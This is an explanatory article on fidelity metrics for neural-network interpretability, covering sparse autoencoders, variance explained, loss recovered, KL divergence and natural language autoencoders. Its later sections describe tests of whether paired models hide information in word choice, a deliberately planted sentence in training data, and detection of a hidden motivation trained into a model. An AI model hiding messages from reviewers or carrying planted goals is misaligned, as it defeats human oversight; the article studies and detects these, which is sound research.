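# Choosing a fidelity metric for interpretability explanations of neural networks

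## What a fidelity metric measures

A fidelity metric measures how much of a neural network's computation is preserved when a researcher replaces part of the network with something simpler. Interpretability is the study of what trained networks compute internally. The field exists because developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Many interpretability methods explain the unreadable numbers inside a network by building a simpler stand-in for them. The stand-in may omit something the network needs, and a fidelity metric measures how much is lost.

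Researchers can choose from at least four fidelity metrics: variance explained, cross-entropy loss recovered, equivalent training compute, and faithfulness under intervention. The choice matters because the same explanation can look nearly complete under one metric and poor under another.

### Next-token prediction and its loss

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives a simplified example with only four possible tokens. After "So long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

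The standard score for such predictions is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, averaged over all $T$ positions in a text:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(w_{t+1}\mid w_1,\dots,w_t)$$

Loss computed with the natural logarithm is measured in nats. If the true next token is "all", the model's loss at that position is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82 nats. If it is "that", the loss is about 2.53 nats. The loss would be zero if the model gave the true token a probability of 1. At every position the model receives the true preceding text, not its own earlier guesses, so a bad prediction does not affect later inputs.

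### Activations and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each position separately. An activation is the vector of numbers that the network computes at one place in this stack for one token.

The activation that matters most here is the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as the sum of the token's original embedding (the vector with which the model first represents the token) and the outputs of all the layers so far. Leaving out some rescaling steps, layer $\ell$ does this:

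$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The residual stream does no processing of its own. It carries everything a later layer gets from an earlier one, which makes it a natural place to examine a model's internals.

The vector is also very hard to interpret. It has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Its individual coordinates have no special status because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole space, rotate the weight matrices to match, and get a model that behaves identically. Looking at single neurons inside the MLPs is of limited help, since many respond to several unrelated concepts. A common hypothesis, superposition, is that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions by storing them as overlapping directions.

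### The sparse autoencoder

If that hypothesis is right, a better description of an activation would list the few directions present in it and how strongly each one is present. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to learn such a description. It is a small separate network that learns to rebuild an activation from a few active units out of a large set. Each unit is a latent, and the set of all latents is the SAE's dictionary. In the basic form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) set out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, an encoder turns the activation $x$ into latent values $z$, and a decoder turns those back into a reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

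$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

The SAE learns the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$. ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros, so a latent is either off or on with some positive strength. Each latent has its own column in $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, which is a fixed direction in activation space. The reconstruction is therefore a constant vector plus a weighted sum of the directions of the latents that are on.

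Training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error and the second is the sum of the latent values, multiplied by a coefficient $\lambda$ that the researcher picks. The second term pushes latents towards zero. What the researcher actually wants to keep low is L0, the average number of latents active per token, but a count stays flat under small adjustments of the latent values and so gives training no slope to follow. The sum of values is a substitute, and an imperfect one. An SAE could satisfy it by making every latent value tiny and every decoder column long, which is why designers usually fix the columns at length one. It also drags down the strength of latents that plainly ought to be on.

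Later designs avoid this. Gao and colleagues drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest latents for each token, which sets L0 directly. JumpReLU, another design, learns a separate threshold for each latent. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses JumpReLU for a set of SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The dictionaries for the smallest model have about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, with targets of 80 and 160 active latents per token.

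So a dense vector becomes a short list of latents with strengths. This counts as an explanation because researchers hope that each latent has a single meaning. One might be active when the text is in French, another when a bracket is still open. If each latent does have a single meaning, the list describes what the model represents at that token. The training loss doesn't enforce this, because it contains only error and sparsity. Researchers assign the meanings afterwards by studying the texts that activate each latent. The remainder, $x - \hat{x}$, gets no description.

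### Splicing the reconstruction into the model

How much does the leftover matter to the model? The usual way to find out is splicing, which means running the model with an activation's reconstruction in the activation's place:

1. Run the original model on a text up to the chosen layer, and take the activation $x$ at each token position.
2. Encode $x$ into latents $z$, most of which will be zero.
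3. Decode $z$ into the reconstruction $\hat{x}$.
4. Put $\hat{x}$ back where $x$ was, and let the remaining layers finish the pass from there.
5. Compare the next-token probabilities that come out with those of the original model on the same text.

Splicing leaves the model's weights unchanged. Suppose the original model gives the true next token, "all", a probability of 0.44 and the spliced model gives it 0.33. The loss at that token rises by 0.29 nats, from 0.82 to 1.11. The average rise over a large body of text is the delta loss. Subtracting the original model's loss isolates the loss added by splicing. Another metric, KL divergence, measures how far the spliced model's whole set of probabilities is from the original's, without using the true next token. Gao and colleagues use both metrics.

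The location of the splice affects how hard the test is. A splice into the residual stream at every position replaces everything the later layers receive. If the SAE covers only one layer's MLP output, the splice replaces one of the many terms summed in the residual stream and leaves the others unchanged. Delta losses from the two kinds of site are therefore not directly comparable.

### Ablation

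Ablation replaces an activation with something deliberately uninformative, whereas splicing replaces it with the explanation's best reconstruction. Researchers use ablation to find out which parts of a model a behaviour depends on. They also use it to set the bottom of a scale, so that they can compare the damage from reconstructing an activation badly with the damage from wiping it out.

Zero ablation replaces the signal with zeros. It is simple, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) cautions that zero is arbitrary and that there is no reason to expect it to be a neutral state for a component. Zero ablation can also take the model well outside its usual range of activations and produce noisy outputs, according to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024). Some of the measured damage then comes from the unusual activations rather than the missing information.

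Mean ablation replaces the signal with its average over many inputs, though the details involve some judgement. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) averages over 20,000 samples, separately for each token position. It does not ablate the beginning-of-text position, because that position is the same for every input and attention heads may attend to it by default when no token in the text gives a strong signal.

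Resample ablation replaces a component's signal with the value it had on another input, which is either drawn at random or a version of the original input with the relevant detail changed.

Mean and resample ablation keep the model closer to its usual activations, and they remove only the information that varies across the chosen set of inputs. For example, if the prompts are all like "The capital of France is" but each names a different country, the average activation still contains the information that a capital city should come next, but no longer contains which country the prompt was about. Resample ablation may replace France with Italy, which gives the model wrong information instead of just removing the right information. Researchers who report an ablation result therefore have to say which kind of ablation they used and over which inputs.

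### Three places to measure

A researcher can compare the activations of the original network and its simplified version, their outputs on ordinary inputs, or their outputs when someone changes the network's internal signals.

Variance explained compares the activation $x$ with its reconstruction $\hat{x}$ directly, so the rest of the model doesn't need to run. He et al. use it as their secondary metric, but note that it measures reconstruction at the activation level and doesn't account for how the errors affect the model's performance.

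Loss recovered and equivalent training compute both measure the model's output on ordinary inputs. Both start from the loss of the same spliced model but scale it differently. Loss recovered compares the delta loss with the increase in loss from ablating the same activation. Equivalent training compute (compute recovered, for short) converts the spliced model's loss into the fraction of the original training compute an ordinary model would need to reach that loss.

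Researchers measure faithfulness under intervention because matching outputs do not prove matching mechanisms. Two networks can give the same answers by different internal algorithms, which Barez and colleagues discuss as the proxy fidelity problem. The experimenter therefore changes something inside the network, for instance by switching off one latent or swapping in its value from another input, and checks whether the output does what the explanation predicts. Researchers can also test a circuit this way, meaning a subset of a network's components and connections proposed as the mechanism of one behaviour. If the circuit is sufficient, the behaviour should survive the ablation of everything else, and if it is necessary, the behaviour should fail when the circuit itself is ablated.

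Splicing is also an intervention, since it overwrites an internal signal. But the only change it makes is to replace that signal with the explanation's version, and a perfect explanation would leave the output unchanged. A faithfulness test adds a further change, which the experimenter has to specify and the explanation has to predict or withstand. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) defines fidelity as the expected value of a bounded score over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions. For the splicing metrics the intervention is fixed, so the choice of text mostly determines what the average is taken over.

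The survey by Barez and colleagues distinguishes ordinary inputs from interventions in much the same way. Its evaluation framework groups unexplained variance and loss recovery under "completeness", meaning how much of the behaviour an explanation accounts for, and necessity, sufficiency and specificity under "causal validity". He and colleagues draw the further distinction between activation and output by reporting activation-level and model-level metrics separately. Both distinctions seem worth keeping. An exact reconstruction guarantees an unchanged output, but the output can also stay the same when the reconstruction is inexact, since later layers may not use the part that is wrong. And an SAE could reconstruct $x$ exactly while splitting it into pieces that correspond to nothing the model uses, in which case we could not predict the effects of switching off a piece from any label on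 it.

### The price in sparsity, and the question of understanding

Using the original activation as its own description gives perfect fidelity but explains nothing. A high fidelity score is therefore useful only if the description is also short. For an SAE, the usual measure of shortness is L0.

Reconstruction error falls as L0, the number of active latents per token, rises. Gao and colleagues note that reconstruction becomes trivial as the number of active latents approaches the number of dimensions in the activation. With no latents active, the decoder returns the same constant vector for every token. The setting of $\lambda$ or $k$ picks a point between these extremes, so an SAE method has a curve of fidelity against L0 rather than a single fidelity score. A claim that one method beats another at a single, unstated L0 is close to meaningless. In *SAEBench*, a set of tests for SAEs, Karvonen,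 Rager and colleagues (2025) recommend training several SAEs at L0 values between 20 and 200, alongside directly comparable baselines.

Even at equal L0, the comparison can mislead if the dictionaries differ in size. Gao and colleagues point out that a larger dictionary makes a low error easier to reach, because a choice among more latents lets more information through. In the limit, an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent could reconstruct everything without explaining anything. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that a stronger sparsity penalty can make features look cleaner while discarding information that causal faithfulness needs. Karvonen and colleagues call the curve "necessary but not sufficient" for judging an SAE, which seems right.

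The curve does not measure whether anyone understands the latents. L0 counts them and fidelity metrics check the reconstruction they produce together, but neither involves interpreting them, so measuring understanding requires a separate test. In the test Karvonen and colleagues use, a language model describes a latent from texts that activate it, then uses the description to predict which new texts will activate it. The score is the accuracy of these predictions and does not depend on reconstruction error. Barez and colleagues propose measuring how much better people predict a model's behaviour with an explanation than without one.

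An explanation can be faithful to the network but hard for people to understand, or the reverse. *From Approximation to Emergence* contrasts a tiny hand-labelled circuit, legible but incomplete, with a massive automatically extracted graph that may be faithful but that nobody can read. The same mismatch can occur within a single latent. Karvonen and colleagues describe one that appears to mean "this word starts with S" and activates for 95% of such words, but not for an arbitrary 5%, because a more specific latent has absorbed that part of its role. The reconstruction need not suffer, since the more specific latent can supply the missing direction, but a person who relies on the label will be wrong about that 5%.

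## Variance explained: error measured in the activations

Variance explained is the share of the variation in a model's activations that a reconstruction reproduces. Researchers often report its complement, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). To get it, they divide the average squared reconstruction error by the variance of the activations:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2}, \qquad \text{variance explained} = 1-\mathrm{FVU}$$

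Here $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over tokens. An FVU of zero means that the reconstruction is exact on every token. An FVU of one means that it is no better than using the mean activation for every token, which an SAE could do with no latents active. If FVU exceeds one, variance explained is negative and the reconstruction is worse than using the mean.

The division puts models on a common scale. Raw squared error depends on the size of a model's activations and on whether the code sums or averages over coordinates, two choices that differ by a factor of 768 in GPT-2 small. Both effects cancel in FVU. Rotating the activation space also leaves FVU unchanged, which is desirable because the coordinates of the residual stream have no special status.

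### Two formulas under one name

The formula above is a ratio of averages: add up the errors over all tokens, add up the squared distances from the mean, and divide once. Some code divides first, computing a ratio for each token and then averaging the ratios:

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{per token}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\lVert x_n-\hat{x}_n\rVert^2}{\lVert x_n-\bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

SAELens, a software library for training SAEs, and SAEBench have both used the per-token version.

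The two calculations can give very different results. Suppose two tokens have squared distances from the mean of 100 and 1, and the SAE's squared errors on them are 1 and 0.5. The ratio of averages is 1.5/101, so about 1.5% of the variance is unexplained. The per-token ratios are 1% and 50%, which average 25.5%. The same reconstructions therefore explain either 98.5% or 74.5% of the variance, depending on which calculation the code uses.

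In the ratio of averages, tokens far from the mean dominate both sums. The average of ratios weights every token's ratio equally, so a single token very close to the mean can ruin the score because its denominator is tiny. It also isn't strictly a fraction of the variance, and some researchers thought it was a bug. The ratio of averages seems the better default, since it extends the usual R² from statistics to vectors. A third version computes FVU separately for each coordinate and averages the results, but it isn't invariant to rotation.

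Across SAEs at the same layer, the ratio of averages is roughly proportional to the average of ratios, so either one ranks those SAEs in about the same order. The proportionality factor changes from layer to layer. Mixing the two formulas in one comparison can mislead. One comparison of SAEs with simple clustering used the ratio of averages for the clusters but took SAE scores computed with the average of ratios, and its striking result no longer held after the mismatch was corrected.

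### What goes into the denominator

The denominator should measure distance from the mean activation. If the code doesn't subtract the mean, the denominator measures distance from zero instead, which makes it too large and inflates variance explained. Suppose the mean has a squared length of 9 and the activations vary around it with a variance of 1. A squared error of 0.2 then gives 80% variance explained with centring and 98% without. The inflation is not always this large. The developer of one set of GPT-2 small SAEs had made this mistake, and the corrected figures were very similar.

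The choice of tokens can matter far more. In many transformers, a few tokens, often including the first in each passage, have enormous values in a few coordinates, called massive activations. These tokens lie so far from the mean that they can account for nearly all of the variance. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the effect on Qwen Scope, a set of SAEs for the model Qwen3-8B. Qwen Scope's developers dropped extreme activations from the training data but did not specify the cutoff. At layer 7, an SAE with 50 active latents has an FVU of 1.02 on all tokens, which is worse than predicting the mean for every token. Excluding the 0.8% of tokens with the largest activation norms lowers its FVU to 0.24. At layer 30, the same kind of exclusion makes an SAE's score worse, lowering its variance explained from 93% to 72%.

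A variance figure is hard to interpret unless you know which tokens it covers. Excluding the extreme tokens makes the figure more representative of ordinary text, but an SAE trained without them may fail badly on them. When Delisle and Tan trained a GPT-2 SAE on filtered activations, it matched a standard SAE on ordinary tokens. On all tokens, its FVU was 3.5, against 0.004 for the standard one, and splicing it in gave a cross-entropy loss of 5.32 nats instead of 4.11.

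Normalisation reduces the influence of extreme tokens without discarding them. The simplest form rescales every activation to the same length before the SAE encodes it, so no token can dominate through length alone. FVU on the rescaled vectors then measures only errors of direction. Splicing the reconstruction into the model still requires restoring the activation's original length, which means storing one number per token that L0 does not count.

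### One direction with most of the variance

Massive activations all point in roughly the same direction, which causes a worse problem than an unstable denominator. The first principal component (PC1) of a set of activations is the direction along which they vary most. Delisle and Tan took residual-stream activations from the middle layers of ten models: GPT-2, four sizes of Pythia, two Llama 3.1 models, two Gemma 2 models, and Qwen-2.5-7B. PC1 accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. They then trained SAEs that keep the 64 largest latents per token, with dictionaries four times as wide as the activation, and measured the error along PC1 separately from the error outside it.

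The arithmetic is short. The part of the error along PC1 is perpendicular to the rest, so by Pythagoras the two squared errors add up to the total. If $w_1$ is PC1's share of the variance, and "content" stands for everything outside PC1, then

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}}$$

SAEs rebuild PC1 almost perfectly. The error along it made up less than 0.3% of the total reconstruction error, so the first term is close to zero. Dropping it leaves

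$$\frac{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}}}{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w_1}$$

If PC1 holds 90% of the variance, the reported score understates the error on everything else tenfold. At 99% it does so a hundredfold. The approximation held to within 0.2% in the nine models on which Delisle and Tan checked it:

| Model | PC1's share of variance | Unexplained, all variance | Unexplained, outside PC1 |
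|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.89% | 0.04% | 33.0% |
| GPT-2 | 96.85% | 0.44% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.74% | 0.83% | 25.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.21% | 0.86% | 22.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.50% | 1.28% | 28.4% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.10% | 1.03% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-70M | 81.92% | 2.04% | 11.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.58% | 4.67% | 20.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.29% | 6.67% | 21.7% |

The Qwen SAEs explain 99.96% of the total variance, the best score in the table, but they miss a third of the variance that remains after PC1 is removed, which is the worst score. Pythia-70M is third from the bottom on total variance but first once PC1 is removed. Ranking these models by total FVU therefore gives a badly wrong order for how well SAEs describe them.

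PC1 is the easiest part of the activation for an SAE to reconstruct, even though the model's performance depends on it. Fixing Qwen's PC1 value at its average raises the loss from 2.58 to 8.44 nats, probably because attention heads use the massive activations as a default place to attend to. But PC1 is a single number per token, and in some models that number depends on little besides the token's position. When Delisle and Tan replaced it in Llama-3.1-8B with its average at the same position, the loss stayed at 2.60.

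### Why the "most important" latents change from run to run

The same direction also distorts the usual method of identifying an SAE's important latents, which is to zero-ablate each latent in turn and rank them by how much the spliced model's loss rises. The top of this ranking should be stable across SAEs trained on the same model, because each SAE should learn the directions that matter a lot to the model.

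Delisle and Tan found the opposite. They trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed, and counted a latent as shared if the other SAE had one pointing in nearly the same direction (cosine similarity of at least 0.7). In GPT-2, on average 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents picked at random. Qwen and the three larger Pythia models showed the same pattern.

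The explanation is that PC1 has no unique sparse description. Let $v$ be the PC1 direction, $u$ any direction perpendicular to it, and $a$ a positive amount of PC1 in the activation. Two latents that lean away from $v$ by an angle $\theta$ on opposite sides can rebuild it exactly:

$$d_{\pm} = \cos\theta\, v \pm \sin\theta\, u, \qquad a\,v = \frac{a}{2\cos\theta}\,(d_+ + d_-)$$

The sideways parts cancel. Any $u$ and any $\theta$ below 90° give a perfect solution, so there are infinitely many, and the random seed determines which one the SAE learns. Delisle and Tan call the latents involved "tiles". They found between 38 and 106 tiles per dictionary, about 1% of the latents in use, and at most 2.6% of the tiles recurred in another run.

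Zeroing one tile does great damage because the tiles' sideways parts no longer cancel. Removing both latents in the example leaves a squared error of $a^2$. Removing only one leaves $a^2/(4\cos^2\theta)$, which is larger than $a^2$ once $\theta$ passes 60° and about eight times as large at 80°. Latents therefore rank higher when they depend on others to cancel their sideways parts. To test this account, Delisle and Tan removed only the sideways part of each top latent, leaving the reconstruction of PC1 unchanged. In four of the models most affected, this reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage.

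Variance explained cannot distinguish the tiled solution from a cleaner one. In GPT-2, adding a penalty on the sum of latent values raised the match rate among the top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9%. Two tiles need larger values than one latent aligned with $v$ to produce the same amount of PC1, so the penalty favours alignment. Unexplained content variance stayed at 13.9% to one decimal place, and L0 fell from 64.0 to 63.5. Many recent SAE designs dropped this penalty because it lowers latent values, but a plot of fidelity against L0 would not have shown its benefit.

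### Taking the direction out

To fix this, Delisle and Tan subtract the PC1 component from every activation, train the SAE on what is left, and add the component back before the reconstruction goes into the model. They call this a bypass. In the models where the top latents had been less stable than the rest, the match rate among the top 50 rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. In the Gemma models, where PC1 is least dominant, the match rate was already around 90% and changed little.

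The bypass also improves the reconstruction. On tokens with massive activations in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen, about 63 of a standard SAE's 64 active latents are partly aligned with PC1, which leaves almost none for content. Freeing these latents cut Qwen's content error by 33.9% and its delta loss by 44%, from 0.115 to 0.065 nats. Total variance explained, the standard score, barely changed, rising from 99.96% to 99.98%.

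Content error fell by only 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models. Part of the gain comes from the one extra number per token that carries PC1. With 63 latents plus that number, Qwen kept nearly all of its gain, while GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B kept 68% to 80% of theirs.

Researchers can sometimes avoid retraining an existing SAE by leaving latents with a noticeable PC1 component out of the importance ranking. This excluded between 0.7% and 3.9% of latents and brought the match rate among the remaining top 50 to between 77.5% and 96%. The corrected ranking also picks out more useful latents. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are" by editing five of the top 50. Correcting the ranking raised the success rate from 0% to 32% in Pythia-1.4B, but the rate was still below 10% in GPT-2 and Qwen, so the correction does not guarantee that the top latents will be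 useful for changing a model's behavior.

The bypass also does not make SAEs reproducible in general. Across whole dictionaries, the match rate with the bypass stayed between 44% and 68%. Some layers need no correction. At the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, for example, PC1 holds only 11% of the variance and the top latents are already stable.

Another experiment on Qwen suggests that the content score is more trustworthy than total variance explained. Whitening rescales the activations before training so that high-variance directions no longer dominate. It cut content error by 39% but made total error 2.4 times as large. The spliced model's loss improved from 2.50 to 2.46 nats, even though total variance explained fell.

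### How published SAEs fare

Most people use SAEs that someone else trained, so it matters how much the problem affects published dictionaries. Delisle and Tan computed the ratio of content FVU to total FVU for several collections. A ratio near 1 means the reported score is about right for content. The median ratio was between 1.02 and 1.05 for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries. It was 1.49 for a Pythia dictionary, 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2, and 98.8 for Qwen Scope with no tokens excluded.

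Preprocessing accounts for much of the spread. Gao and colleagues' OpenAI dictionaries work on normalised activations. For one of them, the ratio is 1.03 on those activations and 10.9 on the model's original ones. Removing the extreme tokens also lowers Qwen Scope's ratio to about 1.03 at early and middle layers. But removing the first token doesn't always help. It lowers PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, while the share stays at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B because massive activations also occur at other positions.

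The length of the test passages can also change the score. The Pythia dictionary explains 97.6% of the variance on passages of 128 tokens, 93.7% at 512 and 88.1% at 2,049. Longer passages contain proportionally fewer first tokens, so PC1, which is easy to explain, makes up a smaller share of the variance. On content alone, the variance explained rises slightly with passage length, from 80.6% to 82.2%.

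A dictionary with a low ratio can still have a large error. The Llama Scope SAEs have ratios close to 1, so their reported scores reflect the error, but they still leave between 32% and 44% of the content variance unexplained at about 30 active latents per token.

### Explanations in plain English

Variance explained applies to any explanation that can be turned back into an activation, including text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) replaces the SAE's list of latents with a few paragraphs of English. Its natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation and writes a description of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and produces an activation. The closer this activation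 is to the original, the higher the variance explained.

Nobody knows what an activation encodes, so researchers can't check the descriptions against known answers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a non-technical account of the same work, says an explanation is good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. Variance explained therefore both defines and measures success here.

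Training has two stages. In the first, Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes what a language model would probably be attending to at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce activations from the summaries. This stage reaches a variance explained of about 0.3 to 0.4. The second stage uses reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for descriptions that the reconstructor can turn back into the original activations, which raises variance explained to between 0.6 and 0.8. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale every activation to length one beforehand, so these figures do not include errors in length and are not directly comparable with the SAE scores above.

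As variance explained rose during training, the descriptions became better at revealing facts that the researchers knew to be in the context. Some gains were small, such as the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA's improvement from 83% to 86% on one classification task. The pattern did not always hold between models. The Opus NLA had lower variance explained than the NLAs for two smaller Claude models, but it did best on four of the five tests.

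Other qualities of the descriptions did not improve with the score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions often made false claims about the text, such as quoting phrases it did not contain, and that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as variance explained rose. Writing quality got steadily worse. In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions became gibberish while the score kept rising.

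The two models might learn to encode information in word choice or ordering rather than in what the descriptions say. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French before reconstruction. The score dropped only slightly, so most of the information the reconstructor uses seems to survive rewording. They also deleted individual claims. On average, deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to determine whether a single claim was true.

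### A planted sentence about Carthage

The verbalizer may learn habits from Claude's guesses during the warm start, so its descriptions may reflect those guesses more than the activations. In August 2026, researchers tested this on Qwen-2.5-7B by tampering with the guesses. They used Anthropic's released code but only a fifth of the documents. With untampered guesses, an NLA trained this way reached a variance explained of 0.70.

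In the first test, every guess ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably added it to each description. Reinforcement learning then removed it completely in fewer than 100 steps, about 12% of the run, probably because descriptions were limited to 150 tokens and a sentence that is the same for every activation doesn't help the reconstructor tell them apart. Dropping it left room for words that raised the score. A subtler version, in which Claude worked a love of Carthage into its metaphors, lasted only a little longer. Mentions fell to 9% of descriptions within 100 steps and to 0.6% within 200.

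Optimising for variance explained removes irrelevant material but is much worse at removing falsehoods. In the harshest test, the researchers asked Claude to write guesses that were related to the text but false, and used them to warm-start an NLA. Its variance explained was 0.33 after the warm start, against 0.61 for the normal NLA. By the end of reinforcement learning it had reached 0.68, nearly level with the normal NLA's 0.70, yet a Claude model that checked its claims against the text judged only 0.7% of them to be true.

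The normal NLA's share of true claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning, even though its variance explained rose from 0.61 to 0.70.

The false text may carry so much information because Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the snippet correctly, even when it was supposed to lie. That word may be most of what the reconstructor needs. An NLA trained on only the final paragraph of each guess, which describes the last token, reached 0.67. The false claims might also be wrong in a systematic way that depends on the text, and the reconstructor could learn to decode them.

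These results come from one small, fairly old model and a small dataset, and larger NLAs do better. In the NLA for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about the theme of a text were true, but only 24% of claims about specific details were. Its variance explained was 0.61, lower than that of the Qwen NLA whose claims were almost all false, so readers can't use variance explained to decide whether to believe an NLA's descriptions.

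NLAs can still provide useful leads. Anthropic reports that when researchers trained a hidden motivation into a model, automated investigators found it in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% without one. Anthropic's researchers read the descriptions for recurring themes and look for independent confirmation, which seems right because the descriptions weren't selected for being true.

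### Where the metric is useful

Despite these drawbacks, variance explained is popular because it takes little compute, needs no labels, and can be measured on any large body of text. Methods can also train on it directly. The denominator depends only on the data, so reducing the squared-error term in an SAE's training loss raises variance explained as computed by the ratio-of-averages formula. NLAs use the same error as a reward.

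Variance explained can also be broken down, since squared errors add up over tokens and over perpendicular directions. A researcher can see which tokens an SAE reconstructs badly, or separate out the error along one direction, as Delisle and Tan did. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) divides the unexplained variance into features missing from the dictionary, a linear error and a nonlinear error. The nonlinear error may limit how far wider dictionaries can reduce the unexplained variance.

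The metric works best for comparing SAEs at the same place in the same model, with the same tokens, L0 and formula. Where one direction dominates, a comparison should give the content score as well as the total. Neither score accounts for how much later layers rely on the direction of an error.

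## Cross-entropy loss recovered: error measured in the predictions

Later layers depend heavily on some parts of an activation and barely use others, so two reconstruction errors of the same size can do very different amounts of damage. Delta loss, the average rise in cross-entropy loss from splicing, measures that damage directly:

$$\Delta L = L_{\text{spliced}} - L_{\text{original}}$$

A delta loss of 0.1 nats means the spliced model typically gives the true next token about 10% less probability than the original model, since $e^{-0.1}$ is about 0.90.

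Whether 0.1 nats is a lot depends on how much the activation matters to the model in the first place. Loss recovered therefore compares the delta loss with the damage from wiping the activation out. Karvonen and colleagues use this formula in SAEBench:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0} = 1 - \frac{\Delta L}{H_0 - H_{\text{orig}}}$$

Here $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the original model's loss, $H^*$ is the spliced model's loss, and $H_0$ is the loss after zero ablation. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and a reconstruction that increases the loss as much as zero ablation scores 0%.

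Take a model with a loss of 2.0, which rises to 13 when a researcher zero-ablates the residual stream at one layer. These are round numbers for illustration, but they are realistic. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, measured 1.97 and 13.04 for the model Pythia-2.8B at layer 4. Now suppose that three dictionaries, A, B and C, raise the loss by 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 nats. Dictionary A's score is

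$$\frac{2.2 - 13}{2.0 - 13} = \frac{10.8}{11} = 98.2\%$$

B scores 99.1% and C scores 99.5%. C does a quarter as much damage as A, but their scores differ by less than 1.5 percentage points.

### How KL divergence differs

Delta loss and loss recovered only use the probability of the true next token, whereas KL divergence covers every possible token. If $P$ is the original model's distribution at some position and $Q$ is the spliced model's, then

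$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_w P(w)\,\ln\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

In the earlier example, the original model gave "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. Suppose splicing swaps these two probabilities. The loss then rises by 0.29 nats if the text continues with "all", falls by 0.29 nats if it continues with "the", and doesn't change if it continues with any other token. The KL divergence is about 0.03 nats in every case.

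Rises and falls in loss can cancel out over a long text, whereas KL divergence can't cancel because it is never negative. If the original model's probabilities exactly matched the real frequencies of the next token, the expected delta loss would equal the expected KL divergence. Real models aren't that well calibrated, so the two metrics can disagree. If the original model is confidently wrong about something, a faithful explanation should reproduce the mistake. An SAE that accidentally corrects it gets a better delta loss but a worse KL divergence. KL divergence therefore seems the better choice for measuring fidelity to the model.

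### The baseline sets the score

Zero ablation is only one way to set the bottom of the scale. Suppose a milder ablation, such as replacing the activation with its mean, raised the example model's loss to 4 rather than 13. The denominator would shrink from 11 to 2:

| Dictionary | Delta loss (nats) | Loss recovered, ablated loss 13 | Loss recovered, ablated loss 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 98.2% | 90.0% |
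| B | 0.10 | 99.1% | 95.0% |
| C | 0.05 | 99.5% | 97.5% |

The dictionaries and the damage they do are the same in both columns. Only the baseline has changed.

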